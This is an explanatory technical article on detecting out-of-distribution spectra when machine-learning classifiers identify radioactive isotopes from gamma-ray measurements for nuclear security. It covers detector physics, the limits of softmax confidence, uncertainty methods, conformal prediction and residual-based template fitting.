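# Out-of-distribution detection for automated gamma-spectrum analysis in nuclear security

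## How does software identify a radioactive source from its gamma spectrum?

Gamma spectrometry identifies radioactive material by the energies of the gamma rays it emits. Isotopes are varieties of an element that differ in their number of neutrons. Unstable isotopes decay at random, and many emit gamma rays at a few fixed energies when they decay. Caesium-137, found in industrial gauges and laboratory calibration sources, produces a gamma ray of 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Potassium-40, present in soil, concrete and the human body, produces one of 1,460 keV. In nuclear security, the technique helps officers decide whether an alarm comes from a patient who has just had a medical scan or from a lost or stolen source.

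Software does a growing share of gamma-spectrum analysis, and it increasingly uses classifiers, which are trained models that name the isotopes in a spectrum or estimate their proportions. A classifier returns an answer for any spectrum, even one unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means catching such spectra before anyone acts on the answer. Much of the difficulty comes from the measurement.

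### From gamma rays to a spectrum

A gamma ray that interacts in a detector deposits some or all of its energy there. In a scintillator such as sodium iodide, this energy produces a flash of light, which a sensor converts into an electrical pulse. In germanium, a semiconductor, the energy frees charge that forms the pulse directly. Either way, the pulse's size is proportional to the energy deposited. For each pulse, the electronics add one count to the corresponding narrow energy bin, or channel. The resulting histogram, often 1,024 channels wide, is the gamma spectrum.

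When a gamma ray leaves all its energy in the detector, the count lands in the photopeak, the feature that identifies the isotope. Often the gamma ray instead gives only part of its energy to an electron, a process called Compton scattering, and escapes with the rest. A 662 keV gamma ray from caesium-137 that scatters once and escapes can deposit up to about 478 keV, so the spectrum has a broad shelf of counts below the peak, called the scattering continuum. Every other gamma emitter produces one too. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) points out that better hardware cannot remove this continuum, because it comes from the way photons interact with matter. A weak peak can easily sit on the continuum of a stronger source.

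Detectors differ most in resolution, the width of a peak at half its height divided by its energy. Phan, Bobin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification*, simulate a sodium iodide detector with a resolution of 6.5% at 662 keV, which makes the caesium peak about 43 keV wide. In a germanium detector, the same peak is only one or two keV wide, so germanium can separate two gamma energies ten keV apart that would merge into a single peak in sodium iodide. Plastic scintillators produce spectra that are nearly all continuum, with hardly any photopeaks, because their light atoms seldom absorb a gamma ray's full energy.

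Despite their poor energy resolution, plastic detectors suit portals that vehicles drive through because large panels are cheap. Germanium needs cooling, so search teams mostly carry room-temperature detectors such as sodium iodide. Most of the software discussed here works on the blurred spectra these detectors produce.

### Background and counting noise

Every spectrum a responder measures includes background radiation, according to PrepareCenter's training slides, *Gamma Spectroscopy for First Responders* (2021). Potassium-40 and the decay products of uranium and thorium, together the main naturally occurring radioactive material (NORM), emit gamma rays from soil and buildings, and cosmic rays add to the background. This background changes from street to street and from hour to hour. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda,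 Minar and colleagues, 2026) tests its models in a simulated city where rain changes the background by washing radioactive lead-214 and bismuth-214 out of the air.

Spectra also vary by chance, because decays are independent random events. The number of counts in a channel follows a Poisson distribution, so if the expected count is n, the measured count typically varies by about √n. In an example from *nuclear measurement fundamental principle spectrum analysis*, by the detector maker Mirion, an hour of counting yields 564 counts with an uncertainty of about 24, or 4.3%. A second hour brings the total to 1,133 but lowers the uncertainty only to 3.0%. An operator must count four times as long to halve the relative uncertainty.

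The relative size of the random fluctuations in a spectrum depends on live time, the time during which the detector was ready to record, which excludes the brief dead time it needs to process each pulse. Suppose the background supplies 300 counts per second and the spectrum has 256 channels. A live time of 60 seconds gives an average of 70 counts per channel, with fluctuations of about 8. One second gives an average of 1.2 counts, with fluctuations about as large as the count itself. A live time of one second is realistic in nuclear security. *GAMMA_FLOW* (Rädle, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source analysis package built for Germany's radiation protection and environment agencies, puts the usual pace in the field at around one spectrum per second.

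Phan and colleagues write the whole measurement in one line:

y ~ Poisson(Xa)

Here y is the list of counts in the channels. Each column of X is a template, the expected noise-free spectrum of one isotope or of the background, scaled so that its channels sum to one. The entries of a are the counts that each component contributes. To identify the source, the software uses y to find which entries of a are above zero. Subtracting a separately measured background does not solve the problem, because the difference contains the noise of both measurements and can even be negative in some channels.

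### What a classifier returns

The older approach is to find peaks in the spectrum and look up their energies in a library. Programmers proposed automatic peak finders as early as 1967, and the method works well when there are enough counts to form clear peaks. Other conventional programs use the whole spectrum, including the continuum. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *FSA Isotope ID* (2019) fits combinations of precomputed templates to the spectrum. A neural network also uses the whole spectrum, but it is fitted in advance, by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the known answers for a large set of example spectra.

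The software usually outputs either a single label or a vector of proportions, which suits spectra that contain several isotopes at once. Bachleda and colleagues' networks choose a label from 25 classes, one for background and 24 for types of source. Rädle and colleagues' program gives proportions, and for one measured spectrum it returned 16% caesium-137 and 83% background. Such figures are shares of the recorded counts. Morrow (2023), in *Questionnaire for Radioisotope Identification and Estimation from Gamma Spectra using PyRIID v2*, notes that converting them into activities, the actual strengths of the sources, requires further assumptions about the detector and the sources.

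Both forms usually share a constraint that matters a great deal for unfamiliar spectra: the outputs sum to one. A network first computes a raw score z for each isotope on its list, and a function called softmax then converts the scores into fractions:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three isotopes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The output therefore omits the overall level of the scores, which might have indicated a poor match to the entire list. An isotope missing from the list has no entry, so the model must divide its share among the listed isotopes. Programs that fit templates and then normalize the result behave the same way, and Rädle and colleagues describe their own package projecting an unknown isotope onto the known ones.

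A model with a "background" class must still choose from a fixed list, because background is just another class, learned from examples of background. Some networks avoid this constraint by giving each isotope a separate score between zero and one. They can reject every isotope on the list, but they are not guaranteed to do so when an unlisted isotope resembles a listed one.

### Why the training spectra are simulated

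Neural networks need far more training examples than anyone has measured. *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (Lalor, Adams and Hagen, 2024) cites an estimate that classifying ordinary photographs with 99% accuracy would take 38 million images per class. Collecting gamma spectra on that scale would be very slow and expensive, and the labels would still be incomplete. An experimenter knows which source is on the table, but nobody can tell which counts came from it and which came from potassium in the floor or cosmic rays. *AI-Enhanced Radiation Classification in ROS* (October 2026), which contributes a new dataset covering seven isotopes, still described large, representative datasets as hard to build.

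Simulation can produce large numbers of labelled spectra. *A Semi-Supervised Learning Method to Produce Explainable Radioisotope Proportion Estimates* (Van Omen and Morrow, 2024) describes a typical procedure. They used GADRAS, Sandia's detector-modelling software, to compute a template for each of six isotopes and four background components as a particular sodium iodide detector would record them. A second program, PyRIID, mixed the templates in random proportions, scaled the source to a random strength, added Poisson noise for a live time of 60 seconds and subtracted an imperfect estimate of the background. Fifteen background mixtures, 300 source mixtures and 200 random draws for each pairing produced 900,000 spectra with exactly known proportions. Simulation is also fast. Lalor, Adams and Hagen generated 1.4 million spectra in under 15 minutes on a laptop, compared with the 10,440 measured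 sodium iodide spectra they had for the same 32 isotopes.

Simulated spectra don't fully match measured ones, so networks trained only on simulations can misidentify real sources. In the 2026 study by Lalor and colleagues, such networks named the isotope correctly in 74% to 82% of measured sodium iodide spectra, depending on the type of network. The same types of network scored 100% after training on measured spectra. Each measurement had only one isotope and a strong signal, so the shortfall reflects the mismatch between simulation and measurement much more than noise.

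Under favourable conditions, models can be trained on measured spectra. *Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (2026) describes models for 65 isotopes trained on about 1,600 measured germanium spectra. The sharp peaks in germanium spectra make this easier because the models can use a table of peak areas instead of learning the shape of the whole spectrum.

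### Familiar, unfamiliar and anomalous spectra

A spectrum is in-distribution if it comes from the range of spectra covered by the model's training set, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For Van Omen and Morrow's network, that range covers six isotopes, one detector and a limited set of backgrounds and source strengths. The most obvious out-of-distribution case is an isotope outside those six, but Morrow's questionnaire also lists detector drift, changed surroundings and a signal weaker than the model supports.

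An OOD detector decides whether to flag each spectrum as unfamiliar. A false alarm is a flag on a familiar spectrum, and a miss is an unfamiliar spectrum that goes unflagged. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar spectra that go unflagged. False-alarm rates can be given per spectrum or per unit of time. Van Omen and Morrow set theirs at 1% per spectrum. Search teams measure false alarms over hours, and *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) gives one per eight hours as an example of an acceptable limit. At one spectrum per second, a 1% rate means 36 false alarms an hour, while one false alarm in eight hours means one in 28,800 spectra.

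Jones and colleagues' limit applies to a different kind of alarm, one that signals a source. Anomaly detection tests whether a spectrum differs from background, regardless of what any classifier was trained on, so a spectrum can be anomalous without being out-of-distribution for a classifier. Jones and colleagues built a model of background alone and tested it on a spectrum containing caesium-137. Adding a caesium template improved the fit so much that the alarm metric reached 36.8, above the threshold of 21.6, which made the spectrum an anomaly. Rädle and colleagues' classifier was trained on caesium-137, so the isotope is in-distribution for it and its answer is worth considering. Van Omen and Morrow deliberately left caesium-137 out of their training set, so the isotope is out-of-distribution for their network and any proportions the network returns are wrong.

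An anomaly alarm is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust the classifier, which can also be unreliable when there is no alarm. For example, a shift in the detector's energy calibration can put a spectrum outside the training range even when no source is present.

### Two definitions of signal-to-noise ratio

Whether a flag works depends heavily on how far the source stands out from the noise, and researchers report this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Unfortunately they use at least two formulas. With S for the counts from the source and B for the counts from background, Morrow uses

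SNR = S/√B

which compares the source with the fluctuation of the background alone. Jones and colleagues use

SNR = S/√(S+B)

which compares it with the fluctuation of everything the detector recorded. Van Omen and Morrow's numbers fit the first formula. One of their simulated spectra has 1,273 source counts over a background of about 18,000 (300 per second for 60 seconds), and 1,273/√18,000 is 9.5, the SNR they report.

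The two formulas nearly agree for a weak source on a large background, because S adds little to the total. They differ more as the source gets stronger, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. An SNR of 100 by the first formula is 76 by the second when the background is 18,000 counts, and 38 when it is 300.

SNR values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and using the same formula only partly solves the problem. With S/√B, an SNR of 10 corresponds to about 1,340 source counts in that 60-second spectrum but only about 170 in a one-second spectrum from the same place, so the shape of the source's spectrum is harder to recognize in the shorter measurement.

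## What makes a spectrum unfamiliar, and does the classifier's confidence reveal it?

A spectrum can fall outside a classifier's training range for several reasons, and in some of these cases the classifier still answers correctly. The worst case is an isotope missing from the training set, because then no answer on the classifier's list can be fully right. Machine-learning researchers call this semantic shift.

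Changes among the listed isotopes are less clear-cut. Lalor and colleagues (2026) sort them by which probability changes, writing x for the spectrum and y for the isotope. Prior shift is a change in P(y), the mix of isotopes, while each isotope's spectra stay the same. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), for example towards noisier spectra, while a given spectrum still indicates the same isotope. Concept shift is a change in P(x | y), so that caesium-137 no longer looks like the caesium-137 in the training set. New surroundings, a drifting energy calibration or another detector can each cause this shift.

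New proportions of known isotopes often do little harm to a network's predictions. Fedon, Mourikis and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on templates with one or two isotopes, and it generalized to spectra with as many as seven. But a network that returns a single label can name at most one isotope in a mixture.

### Altered shapes and drifting calibration

Phan and colleagues measured how much concept shift degrades performance on simulated sodium iodide spectra. Each spectrum had 200 to 100,000 counts and up to four isotopes on top of a known background. They tested convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters along the spectrum, using either one network for all the isotopes or a separate network for each.

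They compared these networks with statistical unmixing, which fits templates directly. Using the notation y ~ Poisson(Xa), unmixing looks for the non-negative counts a that minimize

L = Σₘ [(Xa)ₘ − yₘ log(Xa)ₘ]

where m runs over the channels. It adds isotopes one at a time until a statistical test no longer justifies another. Phan and colleagues set every method to name an absent isotope in about 1% of familiar spectra. They then altered the spectra in two ways. In one test, material around the source absorbed and scattered some of the gamma rays. In the other, the energy scale drifted, as it does when a scintillator's temperature changes.

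The table gives the share of spectra with at least one error, either an absent isotope named or a present one missed.

| Test spectra | One network | Network per isotope | Unmixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the models expect | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Shape altered, models not adapted | 15.0% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Shape altered over a wider range, models adapted | 9.3% | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| Energy drift up to 2%, models not adapted | 14.5% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
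| Energy drift up to 10%, models adapted | 6.3% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

A 2% drift moves the caesium-137 peak from 662 keV to about 649 keV, less than a third of the peak's width in this detector. Unmixing lost the most accuracy because it fits every count, so it adds isotopes that are not there to make up for the mismatch. It missed a present isotope in only 2.2% of the drifted cases, so nearly all its errors were false detections. When Phan and colleagues had the algorithm estimate the drift along with the counts, unmixing was again the most accurate method.

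The single network made no error on 85.5% of the drifted spectra, although it was trained without any. An alarm that fired on every drifted spectrum would therefore flag far more correct answers than incorrect ones.

Moving a classifier to another type of detector changes the widths of the peaks as well as their positions. Lalor, Adams and Hagen expect simple fully connected networks to perform poorly on calibrations and resolutions absent from their training data. Convolutional filters should handle a shifted peak better, but a filter width chosen for one detector may not suit another's peaks.

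### The gap between simulation and measurement

Several of these changes occur at once when a network trained on simulated spectra is applied to real ones. The simulation may have the detector's response, the background and the geometry all slightly wrong. The 2026 study by Lalor and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested whether unlabelled measurements could help. This approach is practical because a team can often record plenty of spectra without knowing exactly what is in them.

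They started with networks trained on about a million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes. They then continued the training with measured spectra from handheld detectors, without telling the networks which isotope each one contained. The most reliable methods worked on the network's features, the numbers it computes in its last layer before the output. One method minimizes

classification error on simulated spectra + λ × MMD²

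where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the simulated and measured features lie, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Another method trains a second network to tell simulated features from measured ones, while the first network learns to make this impossible. Both push the classifier to represent a real spectrum much as it represents a simulated one.

With the MMD penalty, one network's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 90.4% on a lanthanum bromide detector and from 74.9% to 90.5% on sodium iodide. Lanthanum bromide crystals are slightly radioactive and produce an X-ray peak at 32 keV. Without the penalty, the network confused this peak with the 40 keV X-rays of europium-152 and identified only 17% of the potassium-40 spectra. With the penalty, it relied on potassium-40's own peak at 1,460 keV and identified 83%.

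A few labelled spectra help more than many unlabelled ones. In their earlier study, Lalor, Adams and Hagen took a network trained on simulated spectra and trained it further on 64 labelled measurements from the lanthanum bromide detector, reaching 96% accuracy. A network trained on those 64 spectra alone reached 80%.

Adapting a network with unlabelled spectra helped much less with mixtures than with these single-isotope measurements. In another test by Lalor and colleagues, networks trained with one simulation program had to estimate the proportions in mixtures of up to 14 isotopes simulated with another. On a scale where 1 means perfect proportions, the best adaptation method raised one network's score from 0.653 to 0.691, while training directly on the second program's spectra gave 0.895. Adaptation also cannot supply a label for an isotope outside the network's list. If the unlabelled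 measurements included such an isotope, pulling their features towards the simulated ones could even make it look more familiar.

The same study has the clearest evidence that a network can correctly classify spectra that differ from its training data. Before adaptation, Lalor and colleagues trained a simple linear test to tell simulated from measured spectra using the network's features. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen measured spectrum as more likely to be measured than a randomly chosen simulated one. The test scored between 0.98 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, yet the network named the right isotope in about 75% of the measured spectra. A flag based on this test would stop nearly every real measurement, even though about three in four of the stopped answers would be correct.

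### How an unknown isotope can score 0.99

A more direct approach is to measure the classifier's confidence, usually by its largest softmax output. A small invented example shows how this measure can fail.

Suppose a classifier is built to distinguish three isotopes. Technetium-99m, used in medical scans, has a main gamma ray at about 140 keV, caesium-137 has one at 662 keV, and cobalt-60 has two, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV. The classifier calculates the share of the source's counts in each of three energy windows: below 200 keV, 450 to 750 keV, and 1,000 to 1,500 keV. Each isotope's raw score is ten times the share in the window that contains its main gamma rays. This rule works well for separating these three isotopes.

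Suppose a patient arrives who has just had a PET scan with fluorine-18, which is not on the list. Its gamma rays have an energy of 511 keV. In this example, 20% of the counts fall in the low window, 70% in the middle one, none in the high one, and the remaining 10% between windows.

1. The raw scores are 2 for technetium-99m, 7 for caesium-137 and 0 for cobalt-60.
2. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 1,096.6 and 1.
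3. The sum is 1,105, so caesium-137 receives 1,096.6/1,105, or 0.99.

A real caesium-137 source with 60% of its counts in the middle window would score 0.98, slightly less than the 0.99 for the source with the 511 keV peak. That peak is in the wrong place for caesium, but the classifier does not use exact peak position because it can separate its three isotopes without it. The score of 0.99 means only that caesium-137 matches the spectrum better than the two alternatives do.

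With a factor of 20 instead of ten, the same fluorine-18 spectrum would score above 0.9999. Training tends to increase such factors because larger score differences reduce the penalty on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

### Poor probabilities can still rank errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made the largest softmax output a standard test for unfamiliar inputs. They found that this output was a poor estimate of the chance that a classification was correct. Still, correctly classified inputs tended to score higher than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, so a threshold could separate many of them.

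Gamma spectra show the same combination. Lalor and colleagues found that the simulation-trained network's confidence and accuracy on lanthanum bromide spectra differed by about 22 percentage points on average. In about a tenth of the measured spectra, the network gave a wrong isotope at least 700,000 times the probability of the right one.

Yet the entropy of the output, which is low when nearly all of it goes to one isotope and high when several share it, was a good guide to which answers were wrong. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 90% of the time on lanthanum bromide and 92% on sodium iodide. An operator with time to check only some of the answers would find many more errors by starting with the high-entropy ones than by choosing at random. But every isotope in this test was on the network's list, so the result doesn't show how entropy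 behaves when the isotope is missing from the list.

In *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, Doak and Darling (2022) trained a simple classifier on two clusters of artificial points and withheld a third. Uncertainty was high near the boundary between the two known clusters. Unfamiliar points far from that boundary received low uncertainty because the classifier scored one known class well above the other there, despite having no training examples in that region. They therefore recommend measuring unfamiliarity separately and using it alongside uncertainty. The fluorine-18 spectrum is also far from any boundary, well on the caesium side, so it may also receive low uncertainty.

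### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Several networks might disagree about a spectrum that one network classifies with too much confidence. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their answers measures doubt. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over the plausible values. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) explains, it randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, repeats the prediction many times and uses the spread.

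Researchers have used these tools on gamma spectra, but mostly for other purposes. Lalor and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting to put error bars on the accuracy, and did not use disagreement among them to flag individual spectra. *Application of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network to spectral identification of radionuclides* (Daniel, Meuris and colleagues, 2020) describes a Bayesian network trained on simulated spectra and tested on real calibration sources. The network can identify sources the detector has never measured, but only because the simulations include them. The abstract reports no test on an isotope missing from the simulations.

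The spread can also be too small. Monte Carlo dropout produced error ranges that contained the true value less often than they should have in *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* (2026), which deals with photons arriving too close together to separate.

There is a deeper problem when the training set is large. All the networks in an ensemble might learn the same shortcut, such as the energy windows in the fluorine-18 example, and then agree on caesium-137. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, express this by splitting the total uncertainty into two parts:

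total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each network + disagreement between networks

Training a Bayesian classifier on more familiar data narrows the range of plausible weights, so the predictions from those weights disagree less, even on inputs unlike the training data. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the Bayesian version became worse at spotting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. Radioisotope classifiers trained on around a million simulated spectra may well have the same problem.

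Raina and Schmah argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that Bayesian networks are especially valuable when training data are scarce, because they can incorporate prior information. The two findings are compatible, and they suggest that Bayesian methods are more likely to help a classifier trained on a few hundred measured spectra than one trained on plentiful simulated spectra.

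### Energy scores and feature distances

Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, and the energy score puts it back:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

"Energy" here is unrelated to gamma-ray energy. A low E suggests a familiar input. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give E = −2.4, while −8, −9 and −10 give E = 7.6. The energy score can therefore reveal a spectrum that matches nothing on the list. It fails on the fluorine-18 example, where E is −7.0 against −6.0 for real caesium-137, so the unknown isotope looks more familiar than the known one.

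The evidence on energy scores comes from other kinds of data, mainly images. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with the energy score, the largest softmax output, the largest raw score and entropy. With the thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar images, these measures missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Feature distances use the layer before the raw scores. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, describes the training examples of each isotope c by their average feature vector μ_c and the spread of the features by a covariance matrix Σ. For a spectrum with features f, the squared distance is

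D² = min_c (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

A large D² means the features lie far from those of every known isotope, after allowing for how much each feature normally varies. The distance can reveal an unknown isotope only if the network computes features that distinguish it from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

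Rädle and colleagues' software searches for features that help identify unfamiliar gamma spectra. It retrains the model without one isotope, runs the model on spectra of that isotope and finds the feature that best separates known from unknown spectra. It then fits a curve to set the decision boundary, which shifts when the spectra are noisier. The method needs examples of the "unknown" isotope, and the feature it selects may not reveal a different one. In Li and colleagues' image tests, choosing the features that best exposed one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

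### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible isotopes. The developer runs the classifier on labelled spectra that it was not trained on and records the score it gives to the correct isotope each time. For 95% reliability, the developer chooses a threshold that about 95% of those scores exceed. For each new spectrum, the set then includes every isotope above the threshold. If C(x) is the set for spectrum x, the method guarantees

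P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

with α = 0.05 in this case. The guarantee holds for any classifier, however poorly calibrated, provided that the new spectra come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It is an average over many spectra and does not apply to each spectrum separately.

An unfamiliar spectrum breaks that condition, and an isotope missing from the list can never be in the set. An empty set would be a useful warning because it means that no listed isotope scores high enough, but some designs prevent it. *Raman Spectrum Matching with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022), which identifies materials from scattered laser light, always keeps the top-ranked answer so that the set is never empty.

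No one seems to have published a conformal test on gamma spectra, but a mineral-mapping study shows how the warning might work. Bernardini (2026) applied the standard method to images whose spectra differed from those used to set the threshold. At a nominal 95% reliability, 22.9% of the pixels received an empty set. An empty set always omits the correct answer, so no more than about 5% should have been empty if the guarantee still held, and the excess reveals the shift across the whole image. Bernardini then eliminated the empty sets by reweighting the calibration data to match the new images, which helps with mapping familiar minerals but also removes the warning.

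Empty sets are less dependable for a single spectrum because the method relies on the classifier's own score. If the threshold in the earlier example were 0.9, the set for the fluorine-18 spectrum would contain only caesium-137.

### Are these methods answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inherent in these methods. Softmax and entropy measure whether the classifier is unsure which listed label to choose, and feature distances measure whether an input has unusual features, but none of them measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution. A familiar input can be ambiguous, as when an image contains two listed objects. A weak caesium-137 spectrum would be a similar case. An unfamiliar input can also look like a clear example of a listed class, as the fluorine-18 spectrum would.

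One obvious repair is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In one test, a small network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. For gamma spectra, this suggests that a rejection class trained on a few isotopes outside the classifier's list might miss another unlisted isotope if its spectrum looks more like a listed isotope's than like any of the rejection examples.

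Another fix is to train the network to be uncertain on a large collection of unfamiliar examples. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in most tests, but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than ten percentage points. A gamma classifier faces the same trade-off, because it should still recognize caesium-137 when the calibration drifts by 1%.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data would not be enough to build the best detector. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2. Under a correct model of the familiar values, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely, although unfamiliar values are much more likely at 2. The best detector would flag only high values, but designing it would require knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

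*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) agrees that softmax can become more confident far from the training data, especially in simple, low-dimensional problems. But it finds that softmax confidence "performs moderately well" on standard image tests, which it attributes partly to deeper networks being less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The entropy results on gamma spectra are consistent with this. An operator also usually cares more about whether the answer is wrong than about whether the spectrum is statistically different. For that purpose, a score doesn't need to flag a harmless drift that leaves the answer correct.

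The reply is convincing for listed isotopes, where measured spectra support it directly. It is much weaker for unlisted isotopes, because Lalor and colleagues' measurements included none and the image results vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar input. Confidence is therefore a reasonable way to decide which ordinary answers to check first, but a poor basis for ruling out an unknown source. In the fluorine-18 example, the spectrum has a peak at 511 keV and none at 662 keV, which is enough to reject caesium-137. Comparing the spectrum with the caesium template would reveal this mismatch, which the classifier's output does not show.

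## How does a poor fit to known signatures reveal an unfamiliar spectrum?

A spectrum usually contains background and perhaps several sources, so the software has to compare it with every mixture that its templates can produce, rather than with one template at a time. If even the best mixture fits badly, the spectrum contains something that the templates lack. Finding that best mixture is called a subspace fit, and the difference between the spectrum and the fit is called the residual.

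### Fitting a mixture of templates

In the model y ~ Poisson(Xa), the expected spectrum is a sum of templates, each multiplied by the number of counts it contributes. The simplest way to estimate those numbers is non-negative least squares, which minimizes

Σₘ [yₘ − (Xa)ₘ]², with every entry of a at least zero

If â is the solution, the fitted spectrum is ŷ = Xâ and the residual is y − ŷ.

The template weights in the fit cannot be negative because no source removes counts from a detector. This restriction also helps expose unfamiliar spectra, because a fit that could subtract one template from another would reproduce many shapes that no real mixture of the listed sources has.

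A common algorithm for this problem starts with no templates and adds the one that would reduce the error fastest. It then refits and removes any template whose contribution would turn negative. It repeats these steps until no unused template would reduce the error further, and it always finds the lowest possible error.

The fluorine-18 example shows what the residual adds. Splitting the middle energy window in two separates fluorine-18's 511 keV peak from caesium-137's 662 keV peak. The table gives invented but plausible percentages of each source's counts, without background or noise.

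| Energy | Technetium-99m | Caesium-137 | Cobalt-60 | Fluorine-18 | Best fit to fluorine-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 keV | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 200–450 keV | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 450–590 keV | 0 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 4.1 |
| 590–750 keV | 0 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Above 750 keV | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 15.5 |

A program that returned only normalized proportions would report 71% cobalt-60, which is as wrong as the earlier classifier's answer of caesium-137. But the fit has only 4% of the counts between 450 and 590 keV, where the spectrum has 70%, and no mixture of the three templates can match the spectrum there.

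### Measuring the residual

To turn the residual into a flag, the software has to reduce it to a single number. Cosine similarity compares the shapes of the two spectra:

cos = Σₘ yₘŷₘ / (‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖), where ‖y‖ = √(Σₘ yₘ²)

It is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for spectra with no channels in common. The fluorine-18 fit scores 0.38. Explained variance compares the squared residual with the variation of the spectrum around its average channel count ȳ:

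explained variance = 1 − Σₘ (yₘ − ŷₘ)² / Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Both measures rely on squared differences and don't account for counting noise. If one channel has 110 counts where the fit has 100, and another has 14 where the fit has 4, each adds 100 to the squared error. The first excess is an ordinary fluctuation, but chance would produce 14 or more counts in the second channel only about once in 13,000 tries. Most background counts are at low energies, so a small peak at 1,332 keV barely changes the cosine even when it is overwhelming evidence of a source.

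Chi-squared corrects for this by dividing each squared difference by the variance expected in that channel:

χ² = Σₘ (yₘ − ŷₘ)² / ŷₘ

The busy channel now adds 1 and the quiet one 25. This treats the fluctuations as Gaussian, an approximation that Phan, Bobin and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian approach for uncertainty quantification of hybrid spectral unmixing in γ-ray spectrometry*, describe as valid when counts are high. Poisson deviance uses the actual distribution of the counts:

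D = 2 Σₘ [yₘ log(yₘ/ŷₘ) − yₘ + ŷₘ]

The Poisson deviance is twice the difference between the loss L of the fit and the loss of a perfect fit. The busy channel adds 0.97 to the deviance and the quiet one adds 15.1. A channel with no observed counts adds 2ŷₘ, twice the count the fit predicts there.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the spectra after scaling each to sum to one. With p and q for the scaled spectrum and fit, and m for their average,

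JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

This gives small differences in channels with few counts appropriate weight, but the scaling discards the total number of counts. For small differences, χ² is roughly 8N times the divergence, where N is the total count, so the same divergence is much stronger evidence of a misfit in a spectrum of 100,000 counts than in one of 1,000. A fixed cutoff on the divergence cannot suit both.

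Sandia's *Module riid.models.neural_nets.lpe*, part of the PyRIID code, lets users choose among squared error (the default), weighted squared error, chi-squared, two likelihood measures and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Software that judges a fit by its deviance should preferably also minimize the deviance when fitting. One way is to start with positive contributions and repeatedly apply

aⱼ ← aⱼ Σₘ Xₘⱼ yₘ/ŷₘ

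Template j's contribution grows if the spectrum exceeds the fit in the channels where the template is strong. It shrinks if the spectrum falls short there, but never becomes negative.

Preparing the data can undermine these statistics. In *Automatic calibration of gamma-ray detectors deployed in uncontrolled environments*, Salathe, Abgrall and colleagues (2026) warn that converting a measured histogram to a new energy scale destroys its Poisson character, so they convert the templates to the detector's own channels instead. Rädle and colleagues convert the measured spectra to a standard scale. That works for cosine similarity, but it would make a Poisson deviance harder to interpret.

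### Testing one more template

A likelihood-ratio test checks whether adding a particular template improves the fit by more than chance would. Its statistic is the fall in deviance:

ℓ = D(without the template) − D(with the template)

In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization of Gamma-Ray Spectra for Background Modeling*, Bilton, Joshi and colleagues (2019) fit each spectrum with background alone and then with background plus one source. Jones and colleagues repeat this for every source in a library. If the largest ℓ exceeds the threshold, the software raises an alarm and reports the corresponding isotope.

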